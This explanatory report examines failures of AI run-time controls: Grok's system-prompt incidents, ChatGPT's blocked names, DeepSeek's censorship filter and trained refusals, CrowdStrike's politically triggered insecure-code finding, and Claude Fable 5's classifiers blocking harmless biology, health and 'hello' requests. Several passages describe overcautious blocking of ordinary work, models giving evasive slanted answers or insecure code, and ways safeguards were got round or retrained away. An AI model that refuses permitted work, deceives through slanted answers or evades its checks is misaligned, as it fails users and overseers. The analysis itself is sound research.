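xAI said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok", in a passage quoted by Wccftech's *Grok meltdown*. The timing supports part of this claim. By xAI's account the same model was running before and after the update, and the company's engineers traced the behaviour to particular lines by taking them out. That is good evidence that the instructions set off the failure.

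The model probably contributed too. The three instructions contain no antisemitic material, so Grok must have got that from somewhere else. Some of it was in the threads, but Engadget notes that Grok sometimes produced Nazi references without prompting, and those probably drew on its training. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised, since language models first learn from unfiltered online text. He said the changes seemed to have encouraged Grok to reproduce toxic parts of that text.

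Training is also supposed to stop a model from saying such things when its instructions are careless. The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that other models "can't be pushed into racism, Nazism" by a small change of prompt. He offered this as an observation, not a test result. A test would give the three instructions and the same threads to Grok and several competing models, then compare the replies. xAI released the lines it blamed, but its statement did not include the detailed results of its experiments.

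The company was not consistent in this claim. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes the model's behaviour at least as much as a fault in the software around it. Most likely, the old instructions triggered the posts, and the model's training supplied much of their content and did too little to prevent them.

Outsiders also cannot fully separate the effects of the old instructions from those of the ones xAI had added at the weekend, because the company removed the published "politically incorrect" line on 8 July too, the day the posts stopped. Simon Willison, a programmer who follows such changes closely, at first suspected the published lines, but they had been live since the weekend, so the timing somewhat favours xAI's explanation.

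A week later xAI reported two faults in its next model, Grok 4, that no instruction seems to have caused. Willison (2025) records that when users asked for its surname, Grok searched the web, which could lead it to the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions and searched for what Musk or xAI had said in order to agree with them. xAI fixed both faults by adding to the prompt. In one addition, it told Grok not to trust outside sources about itself if "the query is interested in your own identity, behavior, or preferences". The May instruction lacked this kind of limit. Here xAI was using a prompt to correct a tendency that probably came from training.

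### Reviewing a change to the prompt

xAI had a review process throughout, and each change got past it differently. In February the reviewers reportedly missed the new line before a larger update went live. In May someone avoided them, since xAI admitted in a statement quoted by Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) that its review of prompt changes "was circumvented". In July, by the company's account, a software update restored old text. A reviewer who checked only newly written instructions would have had nothing to object to.

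One person can edit a system prompt in minutes, and the edit reaches every conversation that uses it. Retraining is slower. Guzdial told 404 Media that correcting even one false fact in a model would be time-consuming and technically difficult. A prompt change can be undone as quickly as it was made once someone finds the right line, but finding it took longer. In February and May, users were the first to report the problems. After May, xAI promised a round-the-clock monitoring team, but the July instructions went live late in the evening and its staff didn't notice the bad replies until the next morning. Grok kept posting until the afternoon.

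Riedl commented that if a prompt change caused the May episode, xAI had released it without enough testing. Anyone who ran the new prompt on twenty ordinary questions would have seen South Africa come up in the answers. To catch the July fault, a tester would have had to include hostile threads. Both tests would have missed the February line, because it affected only answers to questions about the company's owner and the president, and a reviewer who saw those answers would still have had to be willing to object. Tests also don't stop an employee who can skip them, which is why xAI promised in May to prevent staff from changing the prompt without review.

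### What xAI has published since

In February Babuschkin presented the visible prompt as proof that the system was working. The Decoder pointed out that the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin said this instruction was meant to keep the prompt from appearing in answers by accident. After the May failure xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

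After the July failure, Willison searched the history of xAI's published prompts for the line about offending "politically correct" people and did not find it. xAI was copying its prompts to GitHub by hand, and Willison urged the company to publish each one automatically as it went live. Otherwise, the published text could omit the instructions that caused a failure.

Even so, xAI disclosed more than most of its competitors. *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a November comparison by the Future of Life Institute, lists only xAI and Anthropic as publishing the system prompts of their main products. xAI published the prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, along with the text it inserts when outside developers use its models.

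xAI has not kept this up. In September 2026 xAI's GitHub page gave 18 November 2025 as the date of the last update to the prompts, although the company had updated several of its other projects there in August and September. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) puts the last update in December 2025, which makes little difference. Meanwhile xAI's *Release Notes* list a new model, Grok 4.6, on 12 August 2026. The company may have left its instructions alone for nine months and across a change of model, but that seems unlikely. In spring 2026 Willison (2026) was already calling Anthropic the only major AI lab that published the prompts of its chat products.

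The one substantial release in 2026 came in July, when xAI published the code of Grok Build, its tool for programmers, including the system prompt. Users had just discovered that the tool could upload whole folders of their files to the company's storage. The release did not include the prompts for Grok's replies on X.

The Future of Life Institute also found no published specification of how xAI intends Grok to behave, so outsiders have no official standard to compare its answers with. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies send regulators a report on each model that includes the system prompt. That report would not help a user on X find out why Grok had answered a question about baseball with comments about South Africa.

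## Blocked names in ChatGPT and censored answers in DeepSeek

A system prompt depends on the model, which may follow it too loosely or too literally, as Grok did. The simplest run-time control is ordinary software, separate from the model, that stops any answer containing a string on the developer's blocklist.

### Names that ended a ChatGPT conversation

In late November 2024, users found that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It broke off with an error message and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported the same result for the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard and Jonathan Turley of George Washington University. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) also listed Brian Hood, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

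The names caused no trouble in OpenAI's programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to access its models, or in the Playground, its test site for developers. Willison (2024) also reported that the API worked normally. The API gives access to the models without ChatGPT's surrounding software, so the fault was in that software. If it had been in the models' weights, it should have appeared in the API as well as in ChatGPT.

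The list probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he went to prison for bribery, when he had actually exposed it. He threatened to sue, and according to Ars Technica, the dispute ended in April 2023 when OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. A few months later, Ars Technica noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding when it reached his name. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, citing a nonexistent Washington Post article. Mind Matters pointed out that Scorza sits on the board of Italy's data protection authority. But Mark Walters, who sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, was not on the list, and Turley had neither sued nor heard from the company.

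OpenAI told The Guardian that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name, and it lifted that block about a week after the first Reddit post about it. In a second statement, which Mind Matters quotes from TechCrunch, OpenAI attributed the flag to internal privacy tools and said ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. Neither statement explained the other names, which still caused errors after the fix, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things*.

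Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied that OpenAI knew of the reporting and had not disputed it. A known settlement and matching dates support the link to Hood, but the reasons given for the other names are plausible guesses.

### Why the answer stops in mid-sentence

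ChatGPT displays each token, a word or fragment of a word, as the model writes it. Ars Technica gave the example of a teacher who wants help with a class list that includes a David Mayer. The answer might begin "Priya Anand, Tom Becker, David". Nothing matches the forbidden string yet, because "David" could continue in thousands of ways. The next token might be "May", and David May is somebody else. Only when "er" arrives is the string complete. The filter then acts, but the teacher has already read two and a half names. (The division into tokens here is invented.)

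A plain string filter can only stop an answer, not improve it. The app could hold back the last few words until the filter had checked them, which would keep the name off the screen, but the list would still end at Tom Becker. If the app waited for the whole answer, the teacher would get an error message instead of half a list. To get a finished list, the software would have to ask the model for a version without the name, which wouldn't help because the teacher has a pupil called David Mayer.

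The deeper problem is that the filter uses too little information. In Hood's case, OpenAI needed to prevent a false statement about bribery. Recognising that statement requires understanding the sentence and knowing the facts, so the company blocked his name, which is easy to recognise but also appears in true statements about him. A person given only the string "David Mayer" and the list of blocked names would have made the same mistake as the software, but would have avoided it if they could read the teacher's request.

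Because the block was unconditional, someone other than the user could trigger it. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, put "David Mayer" in faint type inside an image of a mathematical equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. Ars Technica noted that a website owner could use a blocked name in the same way to keep ChatGPT from reading a page.

GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, had an earlier list of this kind. According to NYU's *Banned*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues found that Copilot came with 1,170 blocked words. Besides slurs, the list contained "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Copilot stored the words as hashes, codes that a program computes from text but cannot easily turn back into it. Nobody could read the list by opening the file, but anyone could hash a guess and look for a match.

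Words that are sensitive in conversation are often just labels in a program. In the GitHub thread *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a developer in the fashion industry complained that age and gender were a basic and entirely apolitical part of the company's data. Another user suggested putting "x_" in front of the troublesome word. The thread doesn't show that a word list caused the problem, but a fault that renaming a variable might fix looks much more like string matching than a trained reluctance to discuss gender.

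### DeepSeek's website and its filter

ChatGPT's block on certain names existed only in the app. The Chinese company DeepSeek appears to have applied one policy both in the software around its models and in their training. China's rules for generative AI require services offered to the public to "uphold the core socialist values" and forbid content that may harm national security. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. People could use R1 on DeepSeek's website and app, or download the weights and run the model elsewhere without the company's filter. Researchers could therefore study the effects of the filter and the training more or less separately.

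Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, examined the filters of five Chinese chatbots. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, for 240 in all. They sent each version to DeepSeek's website five times in March 2025, with web search available. They also decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser to compare what DeepSeek's server sent with what stayed on the screen.

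The website blocked 230 of these 1,200 attempts, and 88 of the 240 questions were blocked at least once. In 143 cases the block came after the answer had started to arrive. The server sent text, then a code that indicated a content filter, and the page replaced the text with a message that the topic was out of scope. The removed answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so the reader's computer had often received almost the whole answer before the page removed it.

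The remaining blocks came earlier, on the question itself or after a web search. When DeepSeek blocked a question on arrival, it did so in all five attempts. The Chinese questions it blocked this way included what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and what "May 35th" means, which is code for 4 June, the date of the massacre there. Every question that the input filter blocked contained a combination of keywords that could trigger the filter on its own, which suggests that DeepSeek uses a keyword list much like ChatGPT's, but longer.

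Blocks on answers were less regular. The 143 cases involved 70 questions, whose answers were blocked in about two attempts out of five. The model words its answer differently each time, and only some versions contain something forbidden, so the outcome could vary even if the rule stayed the same.

When Ablove and colleagues asked DeepSeek "Who is the leader of China?", its filter removed the answer in at least four of five attempts in each language. Any correct answer contains the words "Xi Jinping", and the filter presumably treats that name as a warning sign because critical answers contain it too. A human censor who saw the question and answer would have had no reason to delete the answer, since the correct answer is also the official one. This is as clear an out-of-context failure as the teacher's class list.

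DeepSeek's answers were blocked more often when it searched the web. Among questions that were not blocked on arrival, it answered 22.4% after a search and 88.3% without one. Search results may have brought forbidden phrases into the answers, or the model may have searched mainly when the subject was contentious. Ablove and colleagues' figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Refusals in the downloadable model

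In 36 attempts, the website's model itself refused, writing "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and describing itself as an assistant designed to be helpful and harmless. One of these refusals was to a question about the Great Leap Forward, Mao's economic campaign that led to a famine. Ablove and colleagues counted the refusals separately because the server delivered each one as an ordinary finished answer. Users could not easily have told them from blocked questions, since DeepSeek's page gave no warning in either case and the difference was visible only in the network traffic.

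*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari et al., 2025) reports the same refusal, word for word, from R1 running outside DeepSeek's service. No DeepSeek filter was running there, so the refusal must come from the model's weights.

Naseh and colleagues wanted questions that R1 censored for political reasons, not because they were dangerous. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts on Chinese political subjects contained many harmful requests, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of them too. So the researchers took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, gathered questions on them from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and discarded any question that one of three comparison models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they kept the 10,030 questions that R1 censored.

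Only 2.7% of these were outright refusals. In the other 97.3%, R1 skipped its usual reasoning and gave a stock statement favourable to China. When asked about the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement, it replied with a paragraph that contained almost no history and claimed Taiwan had been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times".

Naseh and colleagues then translated the questions and tried the English versions on DeepSeek's other models. The "distilled" models in the table are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers.

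| Model | Language of the question | Share of the 10,030 questions censored |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.57% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.34% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.40% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen-32B | English | 0.30% |
| R1 distilled into Llama-70B | English | 0.15% |

The researchers chose the questions because R1 censored them in English, so the table exaggerates the gap between R1 and everything else. A separate set of 2,880 questions, 30 on each of 96 sensitive topics, avoided that problem. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. Its lowest rate was two thirds, for questions on the Great Leap Forward.

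The decline from Chinese to Farsi is typical of a trained disposition. A keyword filter works in a language only if someone has added that language's words to the list. R1's censorship carried over to Korean and Farsi but weakened, and DeepSeek presumably did not set the 61% rate for Farsi deliberately.

The distilled models had learned to reason from R1's answers but had picked up little of its censorship. In a test by Fortune (2025), a small distilled version running on a laptop answered questions about Tiananmen Square and the repression of the Uyghurs. It declined to answer when asked whether Xi had done anything bad, though it answered the same question about Donald Trump.

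A model can learn R1's censorship from a few examples, even though the distilled models censored at low rates. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. The new model censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science held up. It also censored more questions on other Chinese political topics and sometimes skipped its reasoning on ordinary science questions, although the 30 examples contained no instruction to do either.

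Ablove and colleagues tested the website with DeepSeek-V3, while Naseh and colleagues focused on R1 and used different questions. Neither group sent the same questions to the same model with and without the filter, so these studies don't show how much each layer adds. They do establish that both layers existed and that each could withhold an answer without the other.

### Two kinds of failure and two kinds of repair

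DeepSeek's filter produced the more absurd results. It deleted a correct and harmless answer over a name while the reader watched. R1's stock answers were at least on the subject, and someone who shared the Chinese government's view of Taiwan might have found them reasonable. They were also harder to recognise as censorship than a vanished answer, because a reader could take the slogans for the model's best attempt.

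Ablove and colleagues argue that training alone is too unreliable for strict legal requirements, which would explain why a company might add a filter. They asked Alibaba's chatbot Qwen five times, in Simplified Chinese, why Qin Gang, the former foreign minister, had been dismissed. One answer called it a normal rotation of officials. The other four cited the official announcement of the dismissal and reports of an extramarital affair. If a regulator wanted only the answer about a normal rotation, a filter could catch the other four.

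Removing the two layers of censorship also takes different methods. Running the weights elsewhere avoids the website's filter immediately, but changing the model's own behaviour takes more training. The American company Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, assembled 40,000 prompts about them in several languages, and trained R1 further to produce R1-1776. This version showed none of R1's censorship patterns on Naseh and colleagues' 10,030 questions. The retraining took much more work than deleting "David Mayer" from a list, but Perplexity could do it without DeepSeek's help because the weights were public. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is built into the model but not essential to it.

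A trained policy can also change into a form that is harder to detect. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) tested nine downloadable models, most of them Chinese. In one model family, refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 25% to zero over three generations, while slanted answers rose to their highest level. Counting only refusals would have suggested that censorship had ended. The slant scores came from a single AI judge, and in a related comparison AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as a human rater did. The fall in refusals is therefore more certain than the size of the rise in slant.

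*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that handle pictures and text. The models took the Chinese state's line in 15.98% of answers to Chinese prompts and 5.85% of answers to English ones, and refused less than 5% of the time in either language. The increase from English to Chinese was nearly the same for every family of models, whatever its country of origin. Some of the slant may therefore come from the Chinese text that all these models learned from, without any company intending it.

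Researchers with access to a model's weights or reasoning can examine more than its answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's written reasoning with its final answers and finds that the answers leave out facts present in the reasoning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) describes a method for finding differences between two models without specifying them in advance. The method identified an internal pattern associated with Chinese government positions in a DeepSeek-R1 model and another in Qwen3. Frank removed such a pattern from four models as they ran. Three then answered the sensitive questions accurately, but the fourth made up historical events, apparently because its knowledge of the subject was not separate from the censorship.

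### Did political words make DeepSeek's code less secure?

All of these studies used political questions. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025), the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike looked for an effect of DeepSeek's training in computer code, where politics is irrelevant.

CrowdStrike ran the full downloadable R1, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, on 50 programming tasks from ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. The system prompt described the model as an assistant that generates code. The researchers added phrases such as "for a cybersecurity company", "based in Taiwan" or "run by Uyghurs" to this prompt, singly or combined. They tested 121 variants, including one with no addition, and ran every task five times with each, for 30,250 answers per model. Another language model graded the code from 1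 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). On 85 answers that a person also graded, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

R1's answers contained vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added phrase, and 27.2% of the time when it said the work was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike's summary describes this as an increase of up to 50%, which could be mistaken for percentage points. The rate rose by about eight points, or 43% of the baseline. CrowdStrike also reported significantly less secure code when the prompt mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

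R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Its reasoning sometimes included the remark "Falun Gong is a sensitive group" and then a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike called this behavior an "intrinsic kill switch". It had no filter running, though to a user the refusal would look just like DeepSeek's filter deleting a finished answer.

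The refusals are good evidence of a trained disposition, but they may not be a failure, since DeepSeek may have intended its model not to help Falun Gong with anything, including websites. The insecure code is more clearly a failure, because no developer would want a model to write a worse login page when the customer is Tibetan. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained for this. It suggests that R1 learned to associate such names with something bad and that this association affected its programming, which would mean that narrow training had spread into unrelated behaviour. If so, this would be the best example so far of a trained out-of-context failure. It would also be more dangerous than a chatbot's remark about South Africa, because the user might never notice the insecure code.

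The evidence for it is thin, however. Each variant produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, against about 48 at the baseline. For one comparison chosen in advance, a gap that large would arise by chance roughly 3% of the time. CrowdStrike made 120 comparisons with the baseline, so it would expect three or four gaps that large, in either direction, even if the added words had no effect. A consistent pattern across all the prompts about Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong would answer this objection, but CrowdStrike did not publish the rates for each variant. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that the company had picked its most striking results and assumed that the unpublished figures were less bad. Apparent effects can also disappear with more data. Frank's early round, with eight prompts per condition, suggested political effects in many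 models, but most of them disappeared with 32 prompts.

Even a real difference might have little to do with Chinese politics, because small changes of wording affect the security of generated code in general. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) finds that models write more vulnerable code as requests become less clear and complete, and *The Language of Security* (2026) finds that particular parts of a prompt, and their position in it, affect the result. CrowdStrike's added phrases were irrelevant to the tasks, so they may have been a distraction. Comparison phrases that are equally odd but politically harmless, such as a mention of Bhutan or of a business run by Quakers, can rule this out. CrowdStrike tried neither of these, and the only subjects in its geopolitical phrases without a special sensitivity in China were the United States and the Islamic State.

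The results for the Islamic State prompts also fit poorly with the political explanation. Red Hot Cyber reported that R1 refused about half of those prompts too, and that its remaining answers contained serious errors. R1 may be more likely to refuse or make errors when a prompt mentions any group it associates with danger. Chinese training could still be why it associates Falun Gong with danger, but the insecure code would then be part of a broader fault that other models may share.

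CrowdStrike's results for the distilled Llama-70B model are also hard to reconcile with Naseh and colleagues' work. CrowdStrike found that this smaller model often showed even stronger bias than R1, but it was the least censored model in Naseh and colleagues' table, at 0.15%. If political training caused the insecure code, one would expect less of it from a model that inherited so little of the censorship. The model might have learned R1's associations without its stock phrases, though nobody has shown this.

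*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a LessWrong post by gersonkroiz, describes several attempts to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding. The attempt closest to CrowdStrike's method tested two of its trigger phrases and a control on 20 tasks, five times each. Another asked the AI judge yes-or-no questions about specific flaws. A third used 282 samples from a set of security tests that Meta and CrowdStrike developed, with conventional analysis software instead of an AI judge. None showed a noticeable difference. R1 also solved ordinary programming problems as well as before. In one set of tests, it began to refuse only when the prompt called the customer a Falun Gong terrorist group.

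These attempts don't refute CrowdStrike's finding. With 100 answers per phrase, the closest replication could easily have missed a rise of eight percentage points. Its grader rated about 85% of R1's code as vulnerable even without trigger words, against CrowdStrike's 19%, which left little room for an increase. A commenter who read the code agreed that it was that insecure, so the two teams may have set tasks of very different difficulty or used different thresholds for calling code vulnerable. gersonkroiz acknowledged having no background in security and noted that CrowdStrike had left out many details that a replication would need.

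CrowdStrike sells security products, and its report ends with an invitation to try them. A finding that a popular Chinese model writes unsafe code for political reasons is good publicity for the company, and an American congressman who had sponsored a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices soon cited the finding. This is a reason to ask for the answers and grades behind the numbers, though not to assume that the numbers are wrong. R1's weights are public, so another laboratory could repeat the test with better comparison phrases and a grader that doesn't know which phrase produced which program.

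## Claude Fable 5's safety classifiers and the blocked "hello"

A list of forbidden strings does not account for what a sentence means, which is why ChatGPT could not finish a class list that included a David Mayer. A safety classifier should do better because it learns from examples and can use the whole conversation. Anthropic relied heavily on such classifiers when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The next day, the technology news site The Register reported that the product had blocked the word "hello". Anthropic had warned at launch that it would block some harmless requests, so the case also raises the question of how many such errors a developer should knowingly accept.

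### One model, two products

On 9 June Anthropic released a single model as two products. Fable 5 was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and at first only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use it. Anthropic explained in its launch announcement that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it could cause serious damage if misused.

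Fable 5's new classifiers were designed to detect cybersecurity work, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier detected one of these, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic promised to notify the user each time. The company argued that an answer from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal. It also limited help with developing rival AI models, at first without telling users.

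Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic diverted most requests about biology and chemistry. It worried that the model could now do real scientific work and that well-resourced attackers might use it for risky research. In one test, the model outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without specific training for the task. Scientists use this virus to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

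Anthropic also added what it calls a safety margin. It describes a scale of requests from clearly benign, through ambiguous (such as searching a program for vulnerabilities), to clearly harmful (such as asking for a working attack). The classifiers are meant to block ambiguous and harmful requests. With a safety margin, they also block requests that are probably benign and let through only those that look very clearly safe. This catches more of the harmful requests that look innocent, and someone who deceives the classifier slightly will usually gain access only to something in the margin. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

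Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks. The company presented the strictness as temporary, and Dianne Na Penn, its head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic was already working on improvements to follow the launch.

Using classifiers let Anthropic sell one model in two forms, because it could give a vetted organisation the same model with some of the checks left out. This would have been hard if the restrictions were in the model's weights. Anthropic would have had to train and test a second version for the trusted users, and the two might have differed in other ways. Separate classifiers also make failures easier to attribute. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products reports that the model itself very rarely refused harmless requests, so when Fable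 5 blocked an ordinary question, a classifier was the likely cause.

### Why "hello" set off a classifier

Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported a bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026), an article in The Register, quotes his report. Famulare said the input classifier switched essentially every session to Opus 4.8 on the first turn. In one session, he had typed only "hello!" and the model had not yet opened any files or used any tools.

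Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code review software, summarises Famulare's analysis. He saw the same result in six sessions in a row and concluded that the classifier was scoring the text Claude Code sends with every message. This text includes the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the names of any outside data services the user has connected. One of his connected services was called "IHME_Global_Burden_of_Disease_Historic_Projections".

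The classifier received several pages about programming, a list of names full of disease vocabulary, and one greeting, and had to classify the whole input as allowed or forbidden. If most of the disease vocabulary in its training examples came from requests it was supposed to block, those names would have raised its score, and "hello" contained nothing to lower it. The names were the same in every session, which would explain why the result was also the same.

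Famulare worked this out from outside Anthropic. His explanation fits both what he saw and a separate test in which Fable 5 answered 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics through Claude Code without being blocked. The classifier was therefore probably reacting to something particular to Famulare's account, not just to Claude Code's standard text. Disconnecting the disease services and typing "hello" again would be a more direct test, like the ablations xAI ran on Grok.

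A person would have let the message through whether they saw only the word "hello!" or everything the classifier received, because a disease researcher had evidently just opened a programming tool and said hello. Fable 5's classifier had plenty of context, unlike ChatGPT's name filter, which failed because it used too little. But it apparently gave the irrelevant part too much weight, as Grok did when it answered a baseball question with remarks about South Africa. A classifier that checks everything the model reads has this drawback.

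It is less clear whether Famulare got any notice of the switch. He called it silent, and Hyrax repeats this, but Anthropic had promised to tell users whenever a fallback occurred. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers who use the company's programming interface now receive a code for the policy area of a blocked request, such as "bio" or "cyber", with a short explanation. Famulare could have learned from such a code that a biology classifier was responsible, but not that the name of a data service had triggered it.

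Other users had similar complaints. Claburn lists bug reports about help with an application security architect's résumé and about laboratory management software. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that Fable 5 treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model.

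### Exam questions and health questions

Users share the blocks that annoy them, so these reports can't show how common the problem was. Two tests sent Fable 5 a fixed set of questions and counted the blocks.

The smaller one appeared on a personal web page. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used Claude Code to give Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 the same 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions, with instructions to reply with only the letter of the right answer.

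| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and another about how muscles recover after hard exercise. In this test, the user did not get an answer from Opus either. Claude Code returned an error about a possible breach of Anthropic's usage policy. According to the page, one such error can stop a larger automated job.

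The page emphasizes that Fable 5 blocked school biology more often than virology. With 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would occur about one time in ten even if the classifier treated both subjects alike. The questions were also the first 15 in each list, not a random selection, and the page cautions that Anthropic can change the classifier at any time. But the difference between biology and mathematics is much too large to be chance. Mythos 5 would have been a better comparison than Opus 4.8 because it has the same weights as Fable 5, but the public cannot use it.

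Blocking a question about giraffes as a biological danger is plainly out of context, but it was close to Anthropic's announced plan to divert most biology requests. The classifier may have recognised biology easily, but Anthropic had set it to treat nearly all biology as off limits.

The zero for computer security is harder to interpret because exam questions test factual knowledge, while the cybersecurity classifier may respond mainly to practical work on code. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused their test prompts or passed them to Opus. On one programming test, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

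A larger study from a Boston hospital, *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* (Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues, 2026), tested Fable 5's website with 500 questions of the kind people type into search engines. The researchers entered each question in a new chat between 9 and 12 June. Fable 5 passed 243 of them (48.6%) to Opus before writing anything, and began answering another 21 but stopped partway. It fully answered the remaining 236 (47.2%).

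The blocks were closely associated with certain words. Fable 5 diverted 27 of the 30 questions that contained "cancer" and 21 of the 22 that contained "survive", but only one of 55 questions about diagnosis or treatment. It answered "Does a lump mean cancer?" and diverted "Can you survive ovarian cancer?" It also answered a question about whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but diverted one about whether low blood pressure can. Adiniaev and colleagues point out that these are different questions, and nobody rewrote one question in several ways to isolate the effect of a single word. Even so, it is hard to see why the question about low blood pressure would be more dangerous.

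Adiniaev and colleagues took the first 500 questions in alphabetical order, which gave them too many of some types. When they reweighted the results to match the full collection of 3,173, the rate hardly changed. A more important limitation is that they did not record Opus's answers. Opus would presumably have answered many of the 243 diverted questions well, so the study measures how often Fable 5 handed a question to the weaker model, not how often a question went without a good answer. The researchers worry more about the 21 interrupted answers, because a reader may see the alarming first part of a medical explanation without the qualification that usually follows.

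They also put the same questions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It declined 95 of them, and Fable 5 had diverted only 25 of those 95, so the two companies were evidently guarding against different things.

### How small error rates add up

The 48.6% rate is compatible with Anthropic's figure of less than 5%, because Adiniaev and colleagues counted questions on a single subject, while Anthropic counted sessions on every subject. If one session in twenty consisted of a single health question, and Fable 5 diverted half of these, they would add only 2.5 percentage points to Anthropic's average. A product can therefore have a low average even if it is nearly useless to biologists, as long as it almost never interrupts anyone else.

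The number of requests in a session matters as well. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, or one in a thousand, and that a session contains 50 requests. (All the numbers in this example and the next are invented.) If each request carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one false flag is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^50 = 1 − 0.951 = 0.049

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of requests, about 5% of 50-request sessions would contain at least one false flag. For a coding agent that makes 500 requests in a session, the figure would be 39%. A classifier with a 1% error rate would also affect about 5% of sessions if each had only five requests. It is therefore hard to judge a classifier's accuracy from the share of sessions affected unless the developer also reveals how long the sessions are.

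In real use, the risk of a block isn't independent from one request to the next. Famulare's sessions nearly all failed because they all contained the same service names, while someone who writes about econometrics may never see a block. One flag can also affect the rest of a conversation. Anthropic tells users that after a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until they change it back, and that the flagged text may trigger the classifier again when they do.

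The second example concerns how many of the flags are right. Imagine a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 99 harmful requests and about 1,000 harmless ones, so 91% of its flags are false. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, h the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it flags, then:

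share of flags that are correct = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f)

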